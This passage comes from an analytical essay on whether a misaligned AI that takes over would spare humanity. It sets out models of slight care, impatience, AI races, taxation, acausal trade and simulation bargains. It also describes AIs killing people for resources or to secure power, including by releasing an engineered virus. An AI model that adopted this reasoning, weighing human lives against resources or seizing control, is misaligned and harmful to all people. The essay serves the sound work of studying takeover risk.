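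In an earlier book, *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses the same figure of one part in five billion to argue that humanity needn't rush into space, because the relative loss is what matters. This is right for the decisions he has in mind. A year spent making probes very slightly faster or safer can make up for the delay, since the improvement applies to every galaxy they reach. An AI that waits a year to save its creators gets no such benefit. It gives up about three galaxies in exchange for one inhabited planet.

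### How an AI might weigh a planet against galaxies

Some AIs might set aside a fixed share *s* of their resources for their creators, as some people give away a tenth of their income. Such an AI spares its creators if *s* > *c*. Christiano and Soares were discussing shares of this kind when they talked about a millionth and a trillionth.

An AI with linear values gains equally from every galaxy it adds. Let *V* be the value it puts on everything it could reach, and let *k* be a fixed bonus it gets if its creators survive. It ends up with *V* if it kills them and (1 − *c*)*V* + *k* if it doesn't, so it spares them only if

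*k* > *cV*.

If its values are logarithmic, each doubling of its resources is worth the same to it, and each extra galaxy is worth less than the one before. With total resources *T*, it gets ln *T* if it kills its creators and ln((1 − *c*)*T*) + *k* if it doesn't. The total cancels out, and it spares them if

*k* > −ln(1 − *c*) ≈ *c*.

| The AI's values | Condition for sparing | Requirement for a one-year delay |
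|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | *s* > *c* | A share above 1.8 in ten billion |
| Linear, with a bonus | *k* > *cV* | A bonus worth more than about three galaxies |
| Logarithmic, with a bonus | *k* > *c*, roughly | A bonus above 1.8 in ten billion, where 1 is the value of having 2.7 times as much of everything |

If the universe contained a thousand times as many galaxies, and a year's delay lost a thousand times as many, the share *c* would be the same. The AIs with fixed shares or logarithmic values would therefore decide as before, but the linear AI would need a bonus a thousand times larger. So the vastness of space doesn't make a linear AI's creators any safer. Telling it that they need only a billionth of its resources wouldn't help persuade it, because it would still lose 20 galaxies.

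Most real AIs would presumably have a mixture of values, so Yudkowsky's expectation that at least one of an AI's many drives will be insatiable matters here too. If an AI has a hundred drives, of which ninety-nine are easily satisfied and one is linear, the ninety-nine are soon satisfied, and the value of each remaining galaxy depends only on the linear drive. The AI then behaves like the linear AI in the table. It might still spare its creators, because the linear drive may be weak. If everything that drive could ever obtain mattered only as much as satisfying one of the other drives, *V* would be modest and a small *k* could exceed *cV*.

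The outcome therefore depends on the scale at which training sets the weight of each goal. No training task involves choosing between a planet and a galaxy. An AI might learn to trade off one person against one data centre and apply the same rate at every scale, in which case a few galaxies of data centres would outweigh everyone. Or it might learn roughly what share of its effort each goal deserves, and keep to those shares as it grows. Nobody knows which is more likely.

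Reflection might also change the shape of an AI's values. Yudkowsky argues that an AI content with "good enough" is unstable, since building a relentless successor would also be good enough. This argument applies to AIs that stop caring past some point, but not to AIs with logarithmic values. An AI with logarithmic values always wants more, though each gain matters less to it, so it would lose by building a linear successor that gambled everything on the chance of a larger total. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes still gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI would end up as a maximiser of its top motive, because its motives might not keep sharing control of a single mind.

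### The peaches-and-apples objection

Another commenter accused Greenblatt of treating "slight caring" as if it meant "slight percentage of resources allocated". If you value peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, you buy only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of your fruit budget on apples. With a strong taste for variety you might buy some apples, but with a weaker one you might stop at your five favourite fruits, and apples might be your tenth. By the same reasoning, an AI that slightly liked its creators would use every galaxy for something it liked better. The commenter concluded that small motivations have no effect by default, and can matter only if the AI's values include something extra.

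The fruit comparison depends on an unstated assumption that an apple replaces a whole peach. Even someone with no taste for variety would give up a thousandth of a peach, worth only half a cent, to get an apple. Likewise, a linear AI could spare its creators if the bonus were worth more than what it gave up. The objection works because the AI would have to give up several galaxies, even though they are a small share of the total.

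Other readers made the same point in terms of computing. One thought that most AIs would prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, because humans are so central to the training data, but would rather have one more solar system of computers than a solar system with humans in it. This reader allowed each person eight tonnes of matter, counting their surroundings, and estimated that an ideal computer of that mass could perform about 10³⁹ operations every second. All the computers now in existence would need about three billion years to match one second of its work. Although that looks like a powerful reason to recycle everyone, eight tonnes for each of eight billion people is only about three parts in 10¹⁷ of the Sun's mass.

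Greenblatt answered that he hadn't been assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He uses "slight care" to mean being willing to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning how vast those resources are. He agreed that the kind of care in the fruit example would be outweighed, and that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour whoever was using some of it. But he thinks humans often have another kind of motive. He suggested that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

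His example suggests an aversion to the act of killing as much as a willingness to give up resources, which brings it close to Carlsmith's motives for rejecting certain actions. A linear AI with such an aversion could spare its creators even if their existence added almost nothing to its score. But Greenblatt defines slight care in a way that nearly guarantees it would be enough, so the uncertainty shifts to whether that particular kind of care arises. Human evidence helps less with that question than it seems to, because people who spend a millionth of their income on wildlife have never had to choose between whales and galaxies. One reader who found the computing argument convincing applied it to their own values and concluded that, on reflection, they would most prefer a universe without biological humans.

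The critic who had raised the fruit example accepted that care might come in shares for humans, or for a mind made up of competing subagents, but thought this didn't fit a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning. Another called the idea human insensitivity to scale, and said that a superintelligence with this trait would lose many of its general capabilities. That seems too strong. An AI can reason precisely about large numbers and still have final goals under which each extra unit of a resource adds less value than the last. Similarly, an investor who tries to maximise the logarithm of their wealth values each extra dollar less, yet over a long run of bets will almost certainly end up richer than one who stakes everything each time to maximise expected wealth. The first objection is harder to answer, because a system trained by rewarding it for maximising a single score may well have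 learned something close to linear values.

A commenter pointed out that even an AI that thinks in shares might care about a nearly endless list of other things as much as it cares about humans. If it divided everything equally among *n* causes, each would get 1/*n*, which covers a year's delay as long as *n* is below about five and a half billion. That limit is generous for a list of separate interests, but an AI that cared equally about every whale, chimpanzee and insect could exceed it. Another reader worried that sheltering so many creatures would take far more resources than sheltering people. But such an AI could spare the animals along with the humans by leaving the whole Earth alone, which Greenblatt estimates would delay it by three years or less.

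The writer who gave the fruit example also suggested a toy model in which an AI chooses somewhat at random, favouring options in proportion to how much it likes them. Such an AI might sometimes choose a preserved Earth over something else, but carrying out that choice takes many steps, and it could change its mind at each one. If it has a 90% chance of sticking with the Earth at each step, it gets through a hundred steps only about three times in 100,000. A competent planner wouldn't waver like this, but the toy model shows why a mild preference that appears in an AI's answers may not appear in what it builds. Similarly, the newer language models whose rankings of human lives were consistent made no extra effort to save the people they ranked highest.

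### One star or a billionth of them

One commenter thought it very unlikely that an AI would care about humans, but gave a useful example of one that might. It loses 1 point for every human it kills. It gains 1,000 points for every star it uses for its own purposes, but only 10 for every star it gives to humans, so it has no reason to give them anything beyond survival.

Killing all eight billion people to get one star would gain this AI 1,000 points and lose it eight billion. The loss is eight million times the gain, so the AI spares everyone.

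Now suppose that sparing them means giving up a billionth of the 2 × 10²¹ stars the AI could reach. That is 2 × 10¹² stars, worth 2 × 10¹⁵ points, or 250,000 times the value of all the people. The AI therefore kills them, even though it cares about humans as much as it did in the previous case.

The commenter believed that this AI would slow its expansion to save people, because it values them more than the solar system but less than the reachable universe. By these numbers, it would hardly slow down at all. The eight billion points it assigns to people equal the value of eight million stars. If 160 billion stars become unreachable each year, or about 5,000 a second, the AI would wait no more than 26 minutes. It would have to value each person at about 1.7 stars to accept a month's delay, and at 20 stars to accept a year's.

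The decision changes again if the AI has logarithmic values. Suppose it gains 1,000 points each time its number of stars grows by a factor of 2.7, and still loses 1 point for each human it kills. It would then lose only a millionth of a point by giving up a billionth of its stars, so it would do this to save a single person.

### Impatience, rivals and neglect

The estimates so far are for a patient AI, and patience is a strong assumption. If an AI discounts the future at a rate *r* per year, delaying everything it wants by *t* years loses a fraction 1 − *e*^(−*rt*) of the value, or about *rt* when the delay is short. At 1 per cent a year, a month's delay loses about 0.08 per cent. That is over fifty million times the share of galaxies the AI loses through the same delay, and far more than an AI with a billionth of care would give up.

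Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons why small motives might not be enough, and gives the example of an AI that minds a month's delay more than losing one part in a million. A discount rate of just over 0.001 per cent a year would make an AI that impatient. He adds, as some reassurance, that an impatient AI would have less to gain from a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans. This seems right for a very impatient AI, since winning might be worth much less to it by the time it won, but it is less convincing for a mildly impatient one. At 1 per cent a year, a five-year takeover reduces the value of winning by only about 5 per cent, but a month's delay to spare people loses tens of millions of times more value than it would for a patient AI. Even a patient AI could lose much more by sparing people if it preferred nearby resources, because the Earth is a much larger part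 of the solar system than of the reachable universe.

Competition between AIs can raise the sacrifice needed to spare people just as steeply. Suppose two equally powerful AIs have industries that double every month. If only one pauses for a month to shelter people, it ends up half the size of its rival. If they then divide space in proportion to their size, it gets a third of everything instead of half, losing a third of what it would have had. If both paused for the same month, together they would lose only 1.5 parts in 100 billion. An AI willing to give up a millionth for its creators would join a shared pause but wouldn't pause alone, so two such AIs might end up killing people even though both want them to live.

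Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover, because a lead of a couple of days could win one side a much larger share. *On Eating the Sun* also predicts that competing AIs would turn the Sun into machines quickly, while AIs that acted together might be more cautious about decisions that are hard to reverse. *Space races*, a study of how to settle the universe as fast as possible, considers a race between parts of the same civilisation. A race between AIs might end because one wins or because the strongest reach an agreement, and superintelligent AIs may be much better than governments at checking whether a rival has kept its word. But the Earth is most likely to overheat early in the expansion, when rivals have had the least time to agree. An agreement would also help humans only if the AIs wanted them alive, and the AIs in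 AI 2027 don't.

An AI might also have a strong enough motive to justify sparing humans and still never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, even when these take few resources. He thinks an AI undergoing a huge industrial expansion might do better. The scale would help, since even a very minor aim could have a large staff when a trillionth of the Sun's output is about 20 times all the energy that humanity now uses.

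That assumes the AI already controls the Sun's output, but people would need help before then. Industry would start to overheat the Earth once it gave off about a hundredth as much heat as the planet receives in sunlight, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts. A trillionth of that is 1.7 kilowatts, enough to run the bodies of 17 people and nothing else. An AI that always gave its creators a trillionth of the energy it had at the time would therefore let nearly all of them die before it had enough to save everyone. To save them in time, it would have to give them a larger share early on, based on what it expects to have in the end. One reader of Yudkowsky's post made a similar point, that you would die if an AI would pay a dollar for your survival but its industry had turned air, food and a place to live into expensive manufactured goods.

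In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a collection of forum notes that includes a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin objects to this whole way of reasoning. He points out that when current AIs defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or knowingly malicious character. He expects a significant fraction of misaligned AIs to behave more like that than like an agent calculating how many galaxies it could gain. For example, the result of a physics experiment might throw an AI's understanding of the world into crisis, and it might then set out to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. He also thinks that killing billions by accident while sparing the rest would require an oddly exact amount of care, enough for the AI to choose a gentle takeover but too little for it to mind the deaths.

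Levin describes real bad behaviour, but in systems that can't yet run an industrial economy. An AI that was badly confused in general would struggle to take over and keep power. One that succeeded could still be unreliable about a small aim that had no effect on its success, since nothing would correct the mistake. Irrationality is therefore a bigger danger to an AI's slight care than to its other goals, which is a good reason not to treat *w* > *c* as a guarantee.

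### How often would the care be enough?

Greenblatt guesses that impatience, races and neglect together stop a small motive from being enough about 20 per cent of the time. In a later comment he gave a 35 per cent chance that an AI would itself care enough to give up more than one ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. At Ord's rate, a delay of about six and a half months would lose one ten-billionth. Dividing the 35 per cent by his guess of roughly 50 per cent that an AI is slightly kind in the sense needed suggests a *p*₃ of about 70 per cent, though he may not have meant the two numbers to fit together exactly.

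The critics of his notes would accept hardly any of this for a linear AI. But *p*₃ applies only to AIs whose care already protects their actual creators, and that kind of care probably comes more often from imitating people than from chasing a score. So these AIs are more likely than most to think in shares, to have values that saturate, or to object to killing as such. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of them fit this description and 30 per cent are linear. Suppose also that their care outweighs what a patient AI would lose by sparing its creators in 90 per cent of cases for the first group and 10 per cent for the second. Care would then be enough in 66 per cent of cases overall. Allowing for Greenblatt's 20 per cent lowers *p*₃ to about 53 per cent.

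The split between the two kinds of values affects the result more than any plausible revision to the astronomy. Someone who thinks an AI is as likely as not to end up maximising one thing might split the two kinds equally, which gives 40 per cent. Someone who thinks 80 per cent would be linear gets 21 per cent, and doubling the delay would barely change that. A reader who expects several AIs to be racing each other when the Earth starts heating up should go lower still, since Greenblatt's 20 per cent also has to cover impatience and neglect.

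## Would outside payment or self-interest protect them instead?

An AI that doesn't care enough about its creators to spare them might still keep them alive because it gains something by doing so. The chance of this is *d* in the formula for whether they are spared. Only gains towards the AI's other goals count here, because the earlier terms already cover any liking it has for people. People might be useful to the AI, or someone else who wants them alive might pay it to spare them.

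### Why comparative advantage doesn't protect people

Economists use the idea of comparative advantage to argue that the strong should trade with the weak even if the strong are better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* with two imaginary countries. In Freedonia, ten hot dogs take 6 hours of work and fifteen buns take 4. In Sylvania, either batch takes 10 hours. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, both countries eat as much as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

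Both countries gain from trade because a batch of buns takes Freedonia only two-thirds as long as a batch of hot dogs, while in Sylvania the two take equally long. But this holds only if Sylvania goes on existing, and Freedonia might gain even more by taking Sylvania's land and baking on it.

Trade gives an AI a reason to keep people only if what they make for it, minus what it pays them, is worth more to it than what it could make from the land, energy and matter they use. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans could turn a given amount of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could. He compares buying sunlight from it to selling Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77, which would work only if Arnault wanted the biscuit that much and had no cheaper way to get one. After cars arrived, the work horses could still do was not always worth the cost of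 their hay. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people there, but they sometimes valued the land more than the trade.

### A superintelligence that taxes

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson reaches a more hopeful result. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants only to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that humans own. The AI is too strong for them to punish, and they have nowhere to flee. It can seize everything they have, or tax them and leave enough that they still have a reason to produce zinc.

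Suppose that seizing everything gains the AI *S* in the first year, and only *s* in each later year, because people who have lost everything produce less. Taxing gains it a moderate *T* every year. If a unit of gain next year is worth δ units today, taxing is worth *T*/(1 − δ) in total and seizing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes if

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

With *S* at 100, *T* at 20 and *s* at 5, the threshold is about 0.84, so an AI that discounts next year's gains by less than 16 per cent would rather tax. Thompson expects a digital mind to be much more patient than that, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. He calls such an AI a rational autocrat and argues that, even if it enslaved people, it would give them food and healthcare as long as this raised their output.

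The result depends on the assumption that the AI values what humans produce and can't do better by replacing them. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, suggesting that the AI would save its computing power for problems such as interstellar engineering and leave zinc production to people. But it could build machines to produce the zinc. Suppose it would gain *R* a year by using the humans' land and energy itself. Seizing is then worth *S* + δ*R*/(1 − δ), and if *R* is at least as large as *T*, taxing is never the better choice. A more patient AI is worse for the humans, because it gives more weight to the later years in which it could collect *R*.

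Thompson also considers people who can move to a rival AI that takes less from them, and people who refuse to produce more than they need until the AI pays in advance. Both arrangements require an AI that wants what people produce. For an AI that doesn't, he suggests that people might bribe it to limit the damage it does, as neighbours might pay a factory to pollute less. But they would probably have nothing to offer an AI that needs nothing from them and could take whatever they had. His model better fits an earlier stage, when an AI has no robots to run its power stations and chip factories. The AI might well keep people working then, but it would lose its reason to do so once the robots were ready.

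### Minds kept for sale

An AI might gain more from selling people than from putting them to work. In 2022 Soares suggested that an AI might scan people's brains while killing them, and keep the data in case it later met aliens who would pay for it. David Matolcsi's forum post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes a more elaborate kind of payment. In the comments, Greenblatt added that uploads can be copied for free. The AI could therefore sell the same mind to more than one buyer.

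Matolcsi thinks the nearest expanding alien civilisation is probably at least 100 million light-years away, because otherwise it would already have reached Earth. If that civilisation and the AI set out towards each other today at nearly the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. An AI that discounted the future by only a millionth a year would value a payment made then at about 2 × 10⁻²² of its full amount. Only an almost perfectly patient AI would care about the sale, though storing the data would take few resources.

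The buyer decides what happens after the sale, including whether to run the scans. Some aliens might give the people they bought a pleasant home. But Soares thinks plenty of others would buy people for alien reasons, and he expects the result to be weird rather than nice.

### What decision theory can and can't do

Payment might also come from agents that the AI will never meet. This is called acausal trade, and it requires the AI to act on its predictions about those agents. Soares argued in 2022 that an AI of this type would cooperate only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. He said that people who hoped it would be cooperative by nature and leave humanity a few stars had misunderstood the theory behind such trade.

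Soares's example uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Two agents that can predict each other may cooperate, because each expects that if it betrays, the other will too. But an agent playing against a rock with "cooperate" written on it will betray the rock, because the rock does the same thing either way. He thinks humans who release an AI they don't understand are like the rock. They can't tell whether the AI would later repay them, so their decision to release it doesn't depend on whether it would, and the AI gains nothing by repaying them.

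He also rejected several plans for making an AI believe it might be in a simulation. People today can't build a simulated world good enough to fool a superintelligence. They might instead ask the AI for half the universe and promise to use it to run copies of the AI and reward the well-behaved ones. But if the reward were 1 per cent of the universe, the AI would end up with 51 per cent when it could have had everything. Threatening to punish the copies wouldn't work either, because an agent that gives in to threats attracts more of them.

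### From Nelson to Matolcsi

The simulation idea was much older than this argument. Matolcsi traces it to Rolf Nelson, who raised it on the SL4 message board in 2007. It later appeared briefly in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as "anthropic capture", where the possibility that an AI is in a simulation gives whoever might be running the simulation some influence over it. Matolcsi thought Soares had refuted the weak versions and hadn't dealt with the strongest. In the version he proposed, the payment comes from a civilisation that has already solved alignment:

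1. A civilisation builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It spends a small fraction of its resources simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool an AI that has just become clever enough to take over. If computers can't manage this, the civilisation can let life evolve on real planets while it watches in secret.
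3. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does. To earn a reward, it must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave people otherwise unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do all this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
4. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, which it may use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it harms people or tests its world first, the best it can expect is a server to run on.
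5. A misaligned AI in the real world can't tell that it isn't being tested, so it makes the same commitment. It can then conquer the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will become more and more confident that its world is real, but by then it has already bound itself to leave the people on Earth alone.

Matolcsi used the word "bamboozle" because Soares had, but he says there is no clever trick, just people in successful worlds paying to save people in unsuccessful ones. He also insists that the simulators shouldn't threaten anyone, and that even an uncooperative AI should end up glad to exist.

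### Working out the bet

Let *p* be the probability the AI gives to being in a simulation that rewards it, and let *V* be the number of planets it could take if its world is real. If it spares its creators, it expects

(1 − *p*)(*V* − 1) + 10*p*

planets. If it doesn't, it expects (1 − *p*)*V*. The *V* terms cancel, so it spares them if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means that *p* must be above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The AI can think it is probably in the real world and still take the deal.

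How high *p* is depends on how many simulations there are. If a fraction *q* of civilisations solve alignment and each runs *n* simulations, then

*p* = *qn* / (*qn* + 1 − *q*).

In an example from the comments on Matolcsi's post, half of all civilisations succeed and each runs two simulations. A new AI should then think it has a two in three chance of being in one.

Soares objected that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are. It would compare everything it gives up in real worlds with everything it gains from the simulators. The algebra supports him. If *G* is the payment per simulation and *L* is the AI's loss when its world is real, the AI spares people if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Substituting for *p* turns this into

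*qnG* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

Only the total payment, *nG*, matters. A million simulations with a payment of ten planets each are worth no more to this AI than one with a payment of ten million. Matolcsi agreed, but he didn't want to assume that the first AI to take over would reason this way. Running many simulations might persuade an AI that takes a high chance of being in a simulation seriously but wouldn't trade with a stranger it could only imagine.

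A planet would also be too little to offer the AI, since sparing people would delay its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of its reachable resources, allowing for space that aliens might claim in the meantime. He thinks enough people would give up a fraction of one part in ten million of humanity's resources to cover this. If they gave the full ten-millionth, the deal would work if more than one civilisation in eleven succeeded. At Ord's lower rate of loss, one in about 560 would be enough.

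The payment can also depend on how the AI treats people. Matolcsi would subtract from his ten planets in proportion to the number of people killed in the takeover. He would pay two planets for permanently leaving some human population alive and free, and the same if the AI killed everyone but ran their uploads, provided the uploads had experiences like the originals'. The AI could earn another ten for improving Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't much mind. Soares had argued that humans couldn't tell an AI what they wanted without solving much of the alignment problem. Matolcsi thinks the AI would only have to predict what would earn the reward, as it did in training. This is a good answer to Soares if the AI is motivated by payment, because such an AI has a reason to find out what the buyer means by leaving people alone.

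### Seventy-five coincidences

Soares's main objection was that there may be almost no successful worlds to pay for the failures. He framed this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events at the smallest scale split the world into branches. Someone can give humanity a 20 per cent chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20 per cent of the branches that start from today. Similarly, someone might give a one in a billion chance that something can travel faster than light without thinking that one photon in a billion does. Soares suspected that success or failure was already nearly settled, and that people didn't know which.

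If 75 even-odds coincidences separated this world from success, about 1 in 4 × 10²² branches (one in 2⁷⁵) would succeed. With 2 × 10²¹ stars in reach, survivors who gave away everything could offer about a twentieth of a star for each failed world. That is some 17,000 times the mass of the Earth, which would be enough if they had to make up only for the loss of a planet. But a year's delay loses about 360 billion stars. Survivors who gave everything could make up for that only if there were no more than about 32 coincidences, or about 12 if they gave a millionth of what they had.

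Matolcsi replied that the payment could come from any civilisation similar enough to ours that his proposal is evidence it would make one too. That includes civilisations whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago, so the count shouldn't start from today. He added that survivors could pay more if success were rare. They could also simulate unusually incompetent civilisations, so that an AI that saw its makers fail badly would suspect that others had done better.

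He and Greenblatt also argued that Soares's number didn't fit his choice of career. Whether Soares was born depended on chance events. If chance events since before his birth could change the odds of success by no more than one part in 2⁷⁵, his work couldn't change them by more than that either, and he would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria. Greenblatt supposed that Soares's existence lowers the risk of takeover by one in ten billion. In that case, a single chance event decades ago could have changed the odds by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵.

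Soares answered that a person can reasonably work on a problem whose outcome is already determined if they don't know it. He agreed that 75 coincidences spread over the past 50 years would very likely be enough for success, since they could change who was born. His most extreme claim was about people who could already hear the AI's factories coming. For branches that split off today, his best guess was still that success would take more than 75 coincidences, though he hadn't thought about it much.

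An earlier split produces more survivors, but they have less in common with the people here and many more failed worlds to rescue. Matolcsi's argument therefore makes the figure of 75 less of a problem, but it doesn't show that the payment would be large enough. Greenblatt conceded that trade would be difficult if only one branch in ten billion survived.

### Paying an AI nobody has met

Soares also doubted that survivors could work out what to pay. One failed branch might produce an AI that wants paperclips, and another an AI that wants giant gold obelisks. A commenter supposed that it takes 100 bits to describe an AI's goals, which allows for more than 10³⁰ possible AIs, far too many for one civilisation to pay separately.

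In Matolcsi's proposal, the simulators can see what the simulated AI wants and pay it in that. The offer can influence a real-world AI that loves obelisks even if they never simulated its exact twin, as long as the AI can't rule out that it is in a simulation. In a universe with many branches, each group of survivors could pick an AI at random by simulating how such AIs arise. Each set of goals would then appear about as often among the AIs that are paid as among those that really take over.

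Soares raised a subtler version of the objection. He compared identifying which AIs really existed to reconstructing the exact positions of gas particles that long ago spread out from the corner of a box. Inventing a plausible arrangement is easy, but finding one that really came from the corner is nearly impossible. The survivors might likewise divide their payments among countless AIs that never existed. Matolcsi replied that a young AI would be no better than its simulators at telling which histories were real. The two found this so hard to settle that they arranged to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide.

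Matolcsi and Soares never needed the judges, because Matolcsi persuaded Soares that this part of his argument was wrong while they were working out the terms. Simulators could hide near a real alien species, wait for it to launch a misaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample, so they wouldn't even have to invent a history.

Some goals would still be hard to satisfy through a trade. An AI trained on human data might want to do something terrible to people or other sentient beings, and decent simulators wouldn't give it ten planets for that. Matolcsi would try to find a substitute. For example, an AI that loved hunting foxes might get 30 planets of robot foxes that feel nothing. He acknowledges that there may be no acceptable deal with some AIs.

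One commenter suggested that the victorious AI could also run its own simulations of its early life, using few resources for each, so that its younger self would think it was more likely to be in one of those than in a human test. Matolcsi answered that running the simulations would take relatively few resources, but the AI would also have to outbid people who would give up many planets to save one Earth. An AI that values all planets equally has no reason to do that.

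### Someone has to care

Even if the trade is possible, survivors might prefer to keep their planets. Soares guessed that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two small ones, because people can have more fun together than apart. Matolcsi admits that his deal, which gives up ten planets in one world to save one in another, is a bad one for someone who values every extra planet of happy people equally. He would still make it, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. Since the deal takes such a small share of the survivors' planets, he thinks a minority who feel the same could give up that share themselves, without persuading anyone else.

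Another participant wondered why the survivors wouldn't recreate Earth in their own universe, which seemed much easier than paying a distant AI to spare the original. A copy would satisfy someone who wants more human lives to exist, but not someone who wants the people on the original Earth to go on living.

Payment therefore also depends on care, though not necessarily the AI's own. An AI with no interest in people may spare them because a distant civilisation cares about them slightly. In a comment, Greenblatt supposed that evolved life controls 1 per cent of all resources and would spend a millionth of its share on saving other species from being killed. That is one part in 100 million of all resources, about 55 times what an AI loses through a year's delay at Ord's rate. Soares didn't object to the 1 per cent, but he doubted that aliens would spend so much on strangers when they could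 help species closer to themselves. Other buyers might also offer the AI more for something else.

Matolcsi worried that a million years from now, with the danger long past, his future self might talk himself out of paying, so he wanted to commit in advance. A commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep that promise if it took only one part in 100 million of the fortune. Shlegeris advised against firm commitments because acausal trade could be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands. Matolcsi accepted this and softened his promise: if humanity wins and he is there to see it, he will argue for the scheme and put a significant part of his own resources into it if necessary, unless a serious new objection turns up.

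### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt suggested how self-interest, as well as charity, could motivate payment. Suppose three species each have an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to AI. Before knowing the outcome, each agrees to give up to a thousandth of its resources to save the others if it keeps control. They die only if all three lose control, a one in eight chance, so the agreement cuts each species' risk of dying from 50 to 12.5 per cent.

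Soares objected that the more capable species wouldn't join on these terms. People wouldn't share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour, though they might donate to his medical fund. Likewise, a species that could see it was likely to succeed would look for safer partners. Greenblatt replied that everyone would want the deal before finding out how capable they were, just as a ten-year-old would want health insurance before anyone knew who would smoke. To Soares, this sounded like a deal that would hold only if nobody looked closely at its terms.

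The failures may also be linked. If alignment is too hard for any species about as capable as humans, every species in the pool fails. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of this, and that otherwise each of the three species has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds then falls from 87.5 to 35 per cent. Greenblatt thought a large pool would still contain some survivors. Even in the worst tenth of cases, he expected more than one in a thousand similar civilisations to keep control, which he considered easily enough to pay for the rest.

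### Where the two sides ended up

After the exchange under Matolcsi's post, Soares wrote that he doubted surviving humans would have much to offer. The insurance pool looked expensive to him, and he thought sale to local aliens would matter more. He still recommended that people expect "oblivion". He later conceded a point to Matolcsi, which removed one technical objection but didn't change his overall view. He argued that if simulators can hide near a real alien species and reward its AI for sparing it, they could more simply show themselves and buy the species from the AI. He accepted that the share of aliens who would do this because of a binding agreement, and not on a whim, is larger than his earlier arguments had implied.

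Matolcsi still wanted to run simulations as well, because an AI might eventually learn that it had no friendly aliens within reach. He came to think of the plan as an insurance contract among young civilisations that don't yet know how well they will do. He had hoped for a better bargain with an AI that wants only to survive, which might hand power to an aligned successor in return for a guarantee of its own safety. He dropped most of that hope after commenters pointed out that many other simulators could make it similar offers. He also took seriously the possibility that an AI would dismiss the whole argument and kill everyone. Acausal trade requires an AI to give up something it could have now for a reward it has never seen, and an AI could be very good at seizing power but unwilling to make that trade.

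### Estimating *d*

Greenblatt thought kindness was more likely than insurance to keep humans alive. If kindness didn't provide most of the protection, his "wild guess" was that insurance schemes had a 35 per cent chance of mattering, or 20 per cent given Soares's view of the odds of doom. Another commenter gave a 30 per cent chance that some kind of insurance trade would largely save humanity if nothing that took fewer resources did.

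A more cautious estimate can be made by multiplying the chances of each requirement being met. These might be 40 per cent that the AI takes offers from unseen agents seriously, 50 per cent that the offers exceed what it loses by sparing people, and 60 per cent that the buyers insist on living creators and not just stored scans or altered copies. The product is 12 per cent. Ordinary trade and sales to aliens might add 2 points, for a *d* of about 14 per cent. A reader closer to Soares might choose 20, 20 and 30 per cent, which gives about 1 per cent before the same addition.

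Why the AI's own care failed also affects *d*. If the AI never cared about people, payment could still work. If it cared but was racing a rival, a payment that would be enough for a patient AI with no competitors might be far too small.

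## What could kill them anyway, and how the estimates add up

An AI can have enough reason to keep its creators alive and still kill most of them before that reason has any effect. A faint motive to spare people can protect them from an industrial expansion because the AI gives up very little by sparing them. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt names two other causes of death: killing that helps the AI gain or hold power, and an active desire to do something terrible to people. He thinks a very small motive would do little to prevent either.

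### Killing to win power

A slight motive to spare people wouldn't stop an AI from killing them to improve its chances of taking over, because it has so much to gain from winning. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of taking over if it spares people and a 91 per cent chance if it kills them. Killing them gains it, on average, 1 per cent of everything it could hope to own, so it would spare them only if it valued them at about a hundredth of the reachable universe. That is ten million times as much as a motive of one billionth, and ten times the thousandth at which Greenblatt starts to call a motive large. A motive of one billionth wouldn't be enough even if killing people improved the AI's chances by only one in a million.

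Much depends on whether killing people helps the AI win. If killing them would lower its chance of winning, even a completely indifferent AI will put it off.

Like Shlegeris, Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people. One critic of his notes considered this by far the most plausible route to extinction. People could still threaten an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole by launching missiles, sabotaging it or building a competitor. The critic argued that once such an AI had enough robots to do without people, it could greatly simplify the rest of its plan by releasing an engineered virus.

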